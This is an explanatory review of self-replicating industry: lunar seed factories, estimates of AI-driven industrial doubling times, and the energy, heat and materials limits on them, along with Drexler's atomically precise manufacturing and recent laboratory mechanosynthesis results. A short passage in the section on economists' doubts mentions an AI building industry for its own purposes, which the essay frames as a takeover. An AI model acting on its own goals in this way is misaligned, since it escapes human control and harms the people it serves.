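The size of the first factory hardly matters, but the doubling time has to hold to the end. A single plant drawing 1.7 megawatts would need about 68 doublings to match the Sun's power output, only 24 more than if the project started with all the power humanity uses. At one doubling a year, starting from humanity's power use would take 44 years, and the project would still be only a thousandth finished after 34.

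Living things rarely keep up such steady doubling. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, so 44 doublings would take them less than four days, but they soon run short of light or nutrients. Algae are also a poor model for industry because, as *The AI industrial explosion part 4* points out, they can't generate electricity, support large structures or send energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar choose rats as their cautious example because rats at least have brains and some strength.

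### The parts a factory can't make

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* requires a self-copying factory to have full closure, which means that it can make every component and every tool needed to make the components. A workshop that can make every part of a lathe except the motor doesn't have full closure. Neither does one that can make the motor but not the machine that winds the motor's wire.

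A factory with 96 per cent closure can multiply only as fast as outside suppliers provide the other 4 per cent. Suppose a 100-ton factory can copy itself in a year, except for 4 tons of parts that must come from outside. If the supplier doubles its shipments every year, there will be 1,024 factories after ten years. If the supplier can send only 4 tons a year, there will be 11, because each shipment completes one more factory.

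Robots have been building robots for more than forty years without causing explosive growth. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where robots would make about $70 million worth of other robots a year with only 100 human supervisors. But such a plant buys its metal and chips from other companies and has to find customers for its robots.

### Two plans for the Moon

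*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a 1980 NASA summer study that designed a factory to land on the Moon and copy itself. Robots would strip-mine the soil, melt some of it into basalt slabs to build on, extract metals from the rest with acid, and cast and cut new parts under a canopy of solar cells. The first "seed" would weigh 100 tons, draw 1.7 megawatts and cover a disc 120 metres across. If it doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years and generate about 2 gigawatts, as much as a large power station.

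That result is less impressive than it sounds because, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team assumed the one-year replication time and didn't derive it from the design. Ten doublings would give a thousandfold increase with any design.

Earlier studies had assumed at most 90 to 96 per cent closure for materials, but this one aimed for 100. The engineers tried to list every chemical element the factory would need, and changed the design to avoid exotic ones. They didn't prove that the factory could make all its own parts, which would have required an inventory of every part, including screws and springs.

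The chip plant looks like the weakest point. The team allotted it 7 tons and 20 kilowatts, but one machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire seed. Lunar robots could use much simpler chips, but nobody has shown that a 7-ton plant could make even those from lunar soil.

A 2013 paper by Philip Metzger and three colleagues, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, describes a lunar industry that doesn't need full closure at the start. It begins with simple machines that can't fully copy themselves. People on Earth operate them remotely and send the missing parts, and the industry gradually makes more of its own. In the paper's model, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years grows thirteenfold into 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes to support faster manufacturing could yield as much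 as 40,000 tonnes, nearly a thousandfold increase, and 100,000 robots. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the machines work, which nobody has measured on the Moon.

### An economy without workers

Davidson and Hadshar consider industry on Earth. They expect AI to first direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold, and then replace them with robots that build more robots. They estimate the doubling time at this second stage in two ways.

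The first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (They wrote "billions" in their note but must have meant trillions.) If all that output became new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and earns $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise costs and stretch the payback time to one or two years, but savings on office work would bring it back to about one year. They acknowledge that these estimates are rough. The main text suggests about a year, but the appendix with the calculations ends by suggesting "a few years".

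The $5.4 trillion in their first method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers with ore and electricity, which would have to double too. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used official tables of what some 400 American industries buy from one another. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and computers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it in 1945 to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

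Binder also estimates about a year. In the detailed version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, it is nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week, and 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency. If people consume some of the output, those figures rise to 1.2 and 2.2 years. None of this requires new technology beyond the robots and the AI that runs them. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* cuts the time to between four and eight months by removing offices, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bringing back older production methods that used more labour and less equipment.

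*The AI industrial explosion part 2* explains that today's economy couldn't start at that speed because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Delays also matter more as growth gets faster. If a population of machines would double in a year with no delay, a six-month wait before each new machine starts work raises the doubling time to about 16 months, by the formula in part 3. Machines ten times as productive would double in five weeks without the wait, but in nearly four months with it. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI builds as quickly as the best projects so far and eliminates all the time spent on permits. In space, the months a collector spends travelling to its orbit would be a similar delay.

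Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up, because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. Judging by other industries, they think the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it doubled after every three, and the doubling time started at one year and fell no lower than the rats' six weeks, all 44 doublings would take about nine years. But they acknowledge that one essential kind of machine could hold up the rest if it didn't get cheaper.

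### Robots in 2026

These estimates start from the point when robots can do all the physical work, and robots are still far from that. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been made by May 2025. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

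The dispute is mainly about robots' skill, not their price. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and in Binder's model even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing makes little difference to growth. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and later to perform surgery, and that an AI that could do every remote job could replace the human operator.

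Roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed in 2025, arguing that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity by watching people, because human hands rely on touch and nobody has collected much data about touch. Remote surgery shows that some skilled work needs little touch, but surgical robots are expensive and operate in carefully arranged rooms. A self-copying industry would also need robots that can free a jammed conveyor or repair a leaking pipe.

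### Ore, energy and heat

Mining would not slow the first few doublings much, even if it became much more expensive, because it makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Part 1 estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton as the ore got poorer, which would barely change the growth rate. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown fourfold, but other fuels and solar power could replace it.

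Copper becomes a more serious problem in an economy ten times today's size. Miners would then dig ore with about 0.15 per cent copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Scarce copper wouldn't necessarily stop growth, because aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most wiring.

Energy payback sets a stricter limit, because a power source can't multiply faster than it generates the energy needed to make more. If solar panels take a time *T* to generate the energy used to make them, and all their output goes into making more panels, they need at least 0.69*T* to double. Part 4 puts this payback time at 1.6 years for today's solar power, counting the whole supply chain, so an economy that relied on it couldn't double in less than 13 months. To get round this, Binder proposes a solar panel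 that nobody has built, a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that engineers would staple to the ground and replace after a year. He estimates that the system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would have a payback time of about ten days and could double within a month. Some of the numbers are uncertain. An AI model estimated how light the factories could be, and the batteries need a catalyst to last a year when it has so far been shown to last only hundreds of hours.

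Heat is another limit, since nearly all the energy that people use ends up warming their surroundings. In a 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, Robert Freitas, who worked on the lunar factory, calculated the warming from hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living things and use about 100 megajoules per kilogram. To keep the extra warming to about 4°C, they would have to take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect.

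Ordinary factories face the same limit. Humanity uses 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If nuclear reactors supplied a hundred times as much, which would take less than seven doublings of energy use, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Davidson and Hadshar place the limit where the Earth produces significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. That is much too high, because just matching the sunlight the Earth absorbs would raise the average temperature by about 50°C.

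Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But even if Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would generate only about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is eight doublings from today. The other 36 doublings would have to happen in space, where machines can radiate their heat away but would need materials from the Moon, asteroids or a dismantled planet. Binder's tables describe US factories in 2017 and provide no evidence about how fast industry could grow in space.

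### What economists doubt

Most economists expect nothing like this. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. If so, the two estimates barely conflict, because Acemoglu was forecasting the effect of limited AI and Binder was calculating the effect of full automation. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder, and the person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

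Another doubt is whether there would be enough demand for so much output. A reader of part 1 asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Others replied that governments in an arms race can use any amount of industry, and that an AI building for its own purposes wouldn't need customers. Both replies answer the objection, but they change the forecast from ordinary economic growth to a war economy or a takeover. Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't. This assumes that rival governments couldn't agree on limits and enforce them.

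Some readers of part 1 doubted that production of the most advanced chips could double every year, because the factories are so complex and take so long to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. But spending more doesn't always speed up production, and his tables combine so many products that a shortage of one crucial machine might not show up in them.

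Economists also point out that the tasks hardest to automate tend to hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, they would eventually become the bottleneck. Binder replies that everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably have automated that task too. This is a good answer for the first decade or so, but a 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. By the same arithmetic, an industry could complete all 44 doublings only if people were needed for no more than about one part in 18 trillion of the work.

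## Atomic-scale engineering: the designs and the dispute over them

Binder's fastest factories would take about four months to double. In 1992 Eric Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram factory of a kind nobody has built could make another kilogram of machinery in about an hour. It would use atomically precise manufacturing, with working parts the size of large molecules.

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) suggested designing new proteins to hold reactive molecules in position. Five years later, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described a microscopic robot called an assembler, which would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and could copy itself. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT (Drexler, 1991), concentrates on machinery inside a factory. Drexler has more confidence in that analysis than in the free-moving assemblers that made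 him famous.

### Building by position

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react when they happen to collide. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to making Lego models by shaking a bag of bricks. Drexler's alternative is mechanosynthesis, forming chemical bonds by mechanically pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen site. A tool picks up a small molecule, and an arm or conveyor carries it to the part under construction and presses it into place. The push supplies any energy the reaction needs. A bond forms, and the tool pulls away, leaving the new atoms behind. This must happen in a vacuum, because molecules this reactive would bond with almost anything they touched.

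The machines would be made of stiff, diamond-like solids, mostly carbon. One of Drexler's designs, a set of gears, has about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a haemoglobin molecule.

A single device placing a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Making it in an hour would take about 10¹⁶ devices working at once. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that the robot arm in *Nanosystems* would have about ten million atoms, including its supports, so 10¹⁶ of them would weigh only around two grams. Most of the factory would be machinery for joining parts together. Small arms would join parts into blocks, and larger arms would join those blocks into bigger ones, until the product was large enough to pick up. An arm ten times as long moves a tenth as often but carries much more, so each stage can keep up with the one before.

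Supporters trust this joining stage less than any other part of the plan. Rintamaki, who wants to build such machines, remains sceptical of it until somebody demonstrates it. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* tried to fill the gap left by earlier work, which had given "only incomplete and fragmentary answers" about turning tiny devices into useful products.

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of performance figures. The charity evaluator GiveWell reprinted it in a 2015 review, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

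| Capability | Figure in *Nanosystems* | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning of molecules | Within about 0.1 nanometres | Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart |
| Assembly speed | Over 10⁶ steps a second per device | A bacterial ribosome manages about 20 |
| Output | 1 kg in under 10⁴ seconds (2.8 hours) | The detailed design takes about an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts |
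| Strength under tension | Over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | About 100 times ordinary structural steel |
| Logic gate | Switches in 0.1 nanoseconds, gives off under 10⁻²¹ joules | Today's switch in picoseconds and use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Electric motor | Over 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre | Sunlight striking the whole Earth is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |

The motor figure is for one microscopic motor. The book's best cooling system removes 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre, so if the motors wasted even 1 per cent of their power, a solid block of them would produce heat a hundred times faster than the system could remove it. The logic gates would give off less heat than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, so they would have to compute reversibly. They would also be slower than existing electronics.

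### Heat and misplaced atoms

At room temperature everything shakes, so an arm's tip might miss its target atom and hit a neighbouring one. Drexler treats the arm as a spring. Its tip typically strays by a distance σ = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *k*ₛ is the arm's stiffness, the force needed to push its tip a given distance sideways.

1. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
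2. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. A single carbon–carbon bond is 44 times as stiff, so this is a modest requirement.
3. The formula gives σ = 0.02 nanometres.
4. The next carbon atom is 0.154 nanometres away, or 7.6 times σ.
5. Thermal displacements follow a bell curve, and the chance of straying that far towards a particular neighbour is about 2 in 10¹⁴.

The result depends heavily on step 4. If the molecule could react with the wrong atom after drifting only halfway there, the chance would be about 1 in 13,000. An arm four times as stiff would wobble half as much, which would bring the chance back down to 2 in 10¹⁴. Stiffness is easy to add in a design, because a part twice as big is twice as stiff, as Merkle (1991) pointed out in *Reliability of nanocomputers*. Drexler calculated an error rate of about 1 in 10¹⁵ for the 100-nanometre-long arm in *Nanosystems*.

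Such tiny error rates matter because even small parts contain many atoms. A cube of diamond one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide contains about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. At one error in 10¹⁵ placements, about one cube in 6,000 would have an atom out of place. At one error in 13,000, every cube would have more than 13 million atoms out of place.

Quantum uncertainty also blurs the arm's position, but thermal vibration matters far more at room temperature, according to an encyclopedia entry on Ward's World. Radiation is harder to avoid. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that several per cent of well-designed machines a micrometre across would fail each year, mainly because of natural background radiation, so a factory would need spares.

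The calculation is a good answer to the claim that heat makes precise positioning impossible. But it covers only errors in the tool's position. A molecule in the right place can still react in the wrong way, and the formula can't predict how often that would happen.

### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares start from an existing machine, the ribosome, which builds whatever protein its instructions describe. Almost the same ribosome works in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. Algae contain ribosomes, run on sunlight and copy themselves, so programmable factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across are possible. Ribosomes can also make other materials indirectly, because the proteins they build assemble the mineral in bone and the tough polymer in wood. If Anyone Builds It argues that an engineer could use the same route to make tools out of stronger materials, and then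 use those tools to make better ones.

Evolution hasn't built such machines because each of its small steps has to be useful, and a partly formed robot arm wouldn't help a bacterium. Evolution also works best with the forces that fold proteins, which are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. Engineers have already outdone nature elsewhere, with aircraft that carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can.

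This convincingly explains why the absence of diamond machines in nature isn't evidence against them, but it isn't evidence that they would work. Nature would also have none if dry, rigid machinery were bad at chemistry.

The ribosome is also a much weaker precedent than it appears. It works in water and joins about 20 kinds of amino acid by one kind of bond. It makes a mistake roughly once in every 1,000 to 10,000 amino acids, which cells tolerate because they can destroy faulty proteins and make more. Drexler's devices would work in a vacuum, form several kinds of bond, run 50,000 times faster and make at least a hundred billion times fewer mistakes. Even Rintamaki, despite his enthusiasm, doesn't accept biology as proof that the dry version is possible.

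### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that controlling a chemical reaction would take a separate finger for each of the ten or so atoms involved. Those atoms are close together, and he said the fingers would be too fat to fit among them because fingers are made of atoms too. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would stay attached when the finger reached its target.

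Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers. Each tool carries one reactive molecule, and the surrounding atoms' own bonds hold them in place. To prevent sticking, the designer has to choose a tool that holds its load less tightly than the target will. By 2003 a Japanese group had used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, which shows that neither objection proves impossibility. Stickiness remains a practical problem because every kind of reaction needs a tool that reliably releases its load.

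The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway machines, and Drexler called for research into complete manufacturing systems. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. None of the specialists GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology is feasible.

### Would a good machine turn into an enzyme?

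By 2003 Smalley had a better argument. Bringing two molecules together isn't enough to control a reaction, he said, because the atoms around them also have to move in the right way as they react. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do this by gripping a molecule, changing shape while it reacts, and releasing the product.

Other critics add that a tool that changes shape needs some weak bonds, which make it so floppy that at room temperature it shakes too much to put anything in an exact place. Most enzymes also need water to keep their shape. So, they argue, a designer who starts with a robot arm and fixes its problems one at a time may end up reinventing the living cell, along with its limits.

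Drexler's side accepts part of this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who describes an assembler as a programmable enzyme. But an enzyme must make fairly stable molecules react, whereas Drexler's tools would carry molecules so reactive that a push is enough to start the reaction. Researchers have simulated rigid tool tips that add carbon atoms to diamond and contain nothing like a protein.

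Something still has to make those reactive molecules, and they would destroy any enzyme that tried. The machine also needs a way to check whether each reaction has worked. In a factory, separate equipment can do these jobs. Large pumps can maintain the vacuum, a chemical plant can supply the ingredients, and Drexler includes mechanical probes for checking the shape of a part. A free-living diamond microbe would have to do all of this inside a shell a thousandth of a millimetre wide, while keeping out air and water. The enzyme argument is therefore a serious objection to the microbe and a much weaker one to the factory, though nobody has shown that a full set of reactions would work in either.

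### Surfaces, friction and the first machine

The physicist Richard Jones accepts cells as proof that molecular machinery can work in water, and has concentrated on how hard materials behave at this scale. An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, but one at the surface is missing at least one of them. The spare bonds tend to join with each other, which can change the shape of a very small part. Drexler proposes capping them with hydrogen. There is some natural support for this, since crude oil contains tiny, stable fragments of diamond capped with hydrogen. But a builder has to remove the hydrogen before adding the next atom, and the surface could rearrange itself while it is bare. Drexler's gears also bend the crystal into curves that don't occur in those fragments.

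Jones's other main worry is friction. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and vibrations in one part drain energy from another part sliding past it. Drexler analysed this at length and designed bearings whose two surfaces have atoms at different spacings, so that they can't lock together. In 2004 experimenters observed extremely low friction between surfaces mismatched in this way. Rintamaki still considers friction a bigger problem than positioning errors, and says that later studies of Drexler's mechanical computers found sources of friction he had missed. But in 1996 Drexler and Ralph Merkle calculated that a different design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the one in *Nanosystems*, though they used less cautious assumptions. Neither side has measurements from a working machine.

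If Drexler underestimated drag, running the factory more slowly could compensate. Suppose that all the factory's heat comes from drag, which rises in proportion to speed, and that the drag is a hundred times worse than he calculated. Heat output is then proportional to the square of the speed, so running the factory at a tenth of the speed would bring it back to 1.1 kilowatts. Making a kilogram would take ten hours, which would still be remarkable. Wear is a more serious problem, because slowing down doesn't stop parts from damaging each other every time they touch.

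Jones also doubts that soft, water-based machines could build the hard, dry ones, and this objection has no good answer yet. Drexler's proposed first step is a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in liquid. It would be accurate to about a nanometre, which is ten times too coarse for placing small molecules. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, prefers to start with microscopes that move single atoms, but he expects that approach to work with only a few materials.

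Drexler blames the slow progress partly on a lack of money, because the multibillion-dollar nanotechnology programme that the United States launched in 2001 mostly paid for other things. Jones told GiveWell that the science is simply hard. Both explanations could be true. Jones also estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is 1 per cent of what the American programme would have spent in that time at its 2015 rate. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix thought that a decade might be enough with substantial funding and an agreed plan. Neither materialised, so their forecast remains untested.

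### The 2006 review

The closest thing to an official verdict is a four-page discussion in a 2006 US National Research Council report requested by Congress. The council's committee didn't identify a specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it refused to rely on them. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such factories might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

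Both sides can quote this report. Drexler's supporters point out that a panel of experts looked for a fatal flaw and didn't report one. But four pages is a short review of a long technical book, and failing to find a flaw doesn't confirm that a design works. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had "seen no evidence" in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its report discussed the idea on only two pages, which GiveWell thought were mostly about the assemblers of *Engines of Creation*.

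The committee's position still seems right for the performance figures. Each figure depends on the reactions, the friction and the joining stage all working about as well as Drexler hoped, and nobody has tested any of these in such a machine.

### Grey goo

*Engines of Creation* also introduced "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that turns the living world into copies of itself. *If Anyone Builds It* treats a version of this as a serious possibility, describing replicators made of diamond or iron that run on sunlight and air, double every hour and cut through living cells as a lawnmower cuts grass.

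Sunlight could supply enough energy for this. Turning carbon dioxide into carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, so a solid diamond cube one micrometre wide would need about two minutes of full sunlight on one face to collect the energy for a copy. At 5 per cent efficiency, it would need 40 minutes. Freitas calculated that waste heat would make a fast-growing swarm easier to detect, but the chemistry is a much bigger obstacle. Grey goo is the hardest version of the diamond microbe to build, because it would have to purify its own ingredients, maintain its own vacuum and repair itself outdoors, while competing with bacteria that have had billions of years to adapt.

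Drexler says that grey goo could not arise by accident. A nanofactory that depends on purified chemicals and outside instructions cannot escape and breed any more than a car plant can, so someone would have to design a free-living replicator on purpose. Drexler and Phoenix both think such a replicator is possible in principle, and Phoenix expects that someone will eventually try to make one. But they told GiveWell that other dangers are more likely and would come much sooner. A factory that can copy itself in hours could make enormous numbers of drones or uranium-enrichment centrifuges without ever escaping.

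## Atomic-scale engineering: what has been done in the laboratory

The first organised attempt to build something like Drexler's factory had produced only a few blurred images of diamond when it ended. In 2026 a Canadian company reported placing carbon atoms at chosen sites, two at a time. That is much further than anyone had got before, but still very far from a factory.

### The plan for diamond

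Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration informally in 2000. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple gases such as propane into diamond-like products. The plan had four stages: making mechanosynthesis work on diamond, assembling complicated parts, running millions of assembly lines at once, and building the factory. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reports that the timetable allowed until 2023 for the first three stages and set 2030 as the date for commercial nanofactories.

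By 2010 the group had 25 participants in four countries, nearly all of them theorists. Until 2007 their donated time and equipment were worth only about $200,000 a year. That year they finished analysing 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. One tool they had studied earlier would carry a pair of carbon atoms, bond it to a diamond surface and pull away. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand off it. In the first simulations, the carbon failed to stay on the diamond four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation it stayed every time, so an experiment is needed to settle how reliably the tool would work.

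Philip Moriarty had told supporters in 2004 that even the most basic of these reactions was "practically near-impossible", but he agreed to try. His experiments began in October 2008 with $3 million in funding for five years. He told titotal that his group stopped working on diamond after ten months, with only a few poorly resolved images.

The problems were mostly practical. Moriarty's microscope probed the surface with a very fine tip, which lost its shape whenever it hit something. On silicon he could repair the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, but diamond was too hard for that, so he had to repair the tip on a metal sample and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C makes it clean and flat. Without clear images, he couldn't have told whether a reaction had worked. His group moved to silicon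 and successfully built a tiny mechanical switch, but this didn't involve adding atoms.

In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He added that the theorists might have produced something useful if they had studied silicon as well as carbon.

### A microscope turned upside down

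Work of that kind was already under way in private. Freitas and Merkle had partnered with CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. For years its scientists filed patents instead of submitting papers, as one of them recounts in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). So titotal read the published research fairly, but that research didn't include the most relevant work.

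An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Researchers usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the needle are arranged, which makes it a poor tool for chemistry. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles of needle and surface. They moved a silicon chip with a flat top tens of nanometres wide over a second piece of silicon dotted with identical molecules. When the chip passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the chip's flat top, which is also the surface to be built on.

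This avoids both of Moriarty's problems. A spoiled tip hardly matters because the operator can move to another molecule nearby, and reheating can clean the same chip at least a dozen times.

Each molecule is a rigid cage with three legs that grip the silicon below. A germanium atom on top holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair. In their first test, Barrera and colleagues removed the iodine and used the bare carbon to pull a chosen hydrogen atom from the chip, which worked in 27 of 28 trials.

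Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the same molecule to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. One transfer goes like this:

1. The operator scans the chip and chooses a site. Hydrogen atoms cover the silicon, so it has no free bonds.
2. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
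3. Away from the site, a higher voltage removes the molecule's iodine cap and exposes the carbon.
4. The operator centres the molecule under the two bare silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force can drive the reaction.
5. The chip approaches the molecule and backs off again, going 50 picometres deeper each time (about a third of the distance between carbon atoms in diamond). The operator takes an image after each increase in depth.
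6. Once they are close enough, the carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the chip retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium snaps. The carbon pair stays on the chip, topples across the groove and bonds to the other silicon atom.
7. The image changes because the molecule has lost its carbon. The operator moves to a fresh molecule and scans the site again to check the result.

The sixth step comes from a simulation, since the microscope shows only the states before and after. Smalley expected trouble from "sticky fingers" at this step: if the new bond to silicon broke first, the carbon would leave with the tool. The team calculated bond strengths of 5.20 electronvolts for germanium and 5.14 for silicon, so if anything the carbon should have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the chip. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics website whose writers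 hope for molecular repair of frozen patients, concludes that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are design problems rather than prohibitions, which seems right for these few reactions.

### How often it works

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
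| Lengthen the other pair, next to that chain | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin, with a redesigned tool | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin, with the same tool | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The largest carbon pattern has nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. Once in place, the pairs survived days to weeks of scanning.

The 84 per cent comes from only 32 attempts, and the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. One wrong product appeared repeatedly, and Cowie and colleagues suspect that either the tool or the half-finished chain had bonded to the neighbouring chain. This kind of failure is worrying because nearly every site in a solid block has close neighbours.

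*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports the silicon results. On silicon without the protective hydrogen, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that removed silicon every time, the chemists replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This small change to the molecule made the tool reliable in these trials, as Drexler's approach requires, but 163 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Drexler calculated a rate of 1 in 10¹⁵ for positioning errors alone.

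### What remains unproven

Nobody has yet done this on diamond. The carbon lies on silicon in pairs and short chains of up to four atoms. The experiments also hardly test Drexler's answer to the problem of heat, because they were done in extreme cold. By his spring formula, an arm at 4 kelvin shakes about a ninth as much as one at room temperature. The silicon removal at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is a better test, because an arm there shakes about half as much as at room temperature.

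Identifying the products takes some interpretation. No one had reported the four-atom chain before, so Cowie and colleagues compared a microscope image of it with a simulated one. The two images agree on the overall shape, but the simulated one has a dark line that is missing from the microscope image. They attribute this difference to limited resolution. Their other evidence includes calculations in which this arrangement is the most stable of the candidates.

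All of the evidence also comes from one company. Blue and colleagues declare that every author works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the work. They also say that the company keeps the underlying data as intellectual property, though academics may ask for it. The papers are preprints. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), a conference abstract from June 2026, listed the first microscope paper as "submitted for peer review". No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, which would require the unusual microscope and the custom molecules.

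### From eighteen atoms to a gram

If each step works 93 per cent of the time, the chance of nine successes in a row is 0.93⁹, or about 52 per cent. The chance of 100 in a row is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent. A machine part with thousands of atoms would essentially never come out right.

Error correction could change this. If the operator could detect and undo every failure, 100 steps would take only about 108 attempts on average. The microscope is well suited to detecting failures because it checks the site after every step, but undoing them is harder. In one example, Blue and colleagues used another tool to remove a loose silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface. A misplaced carbon pair would presumably be harder to remove, since its bonds to silicon are about twice as strong as those between silicon atoms.

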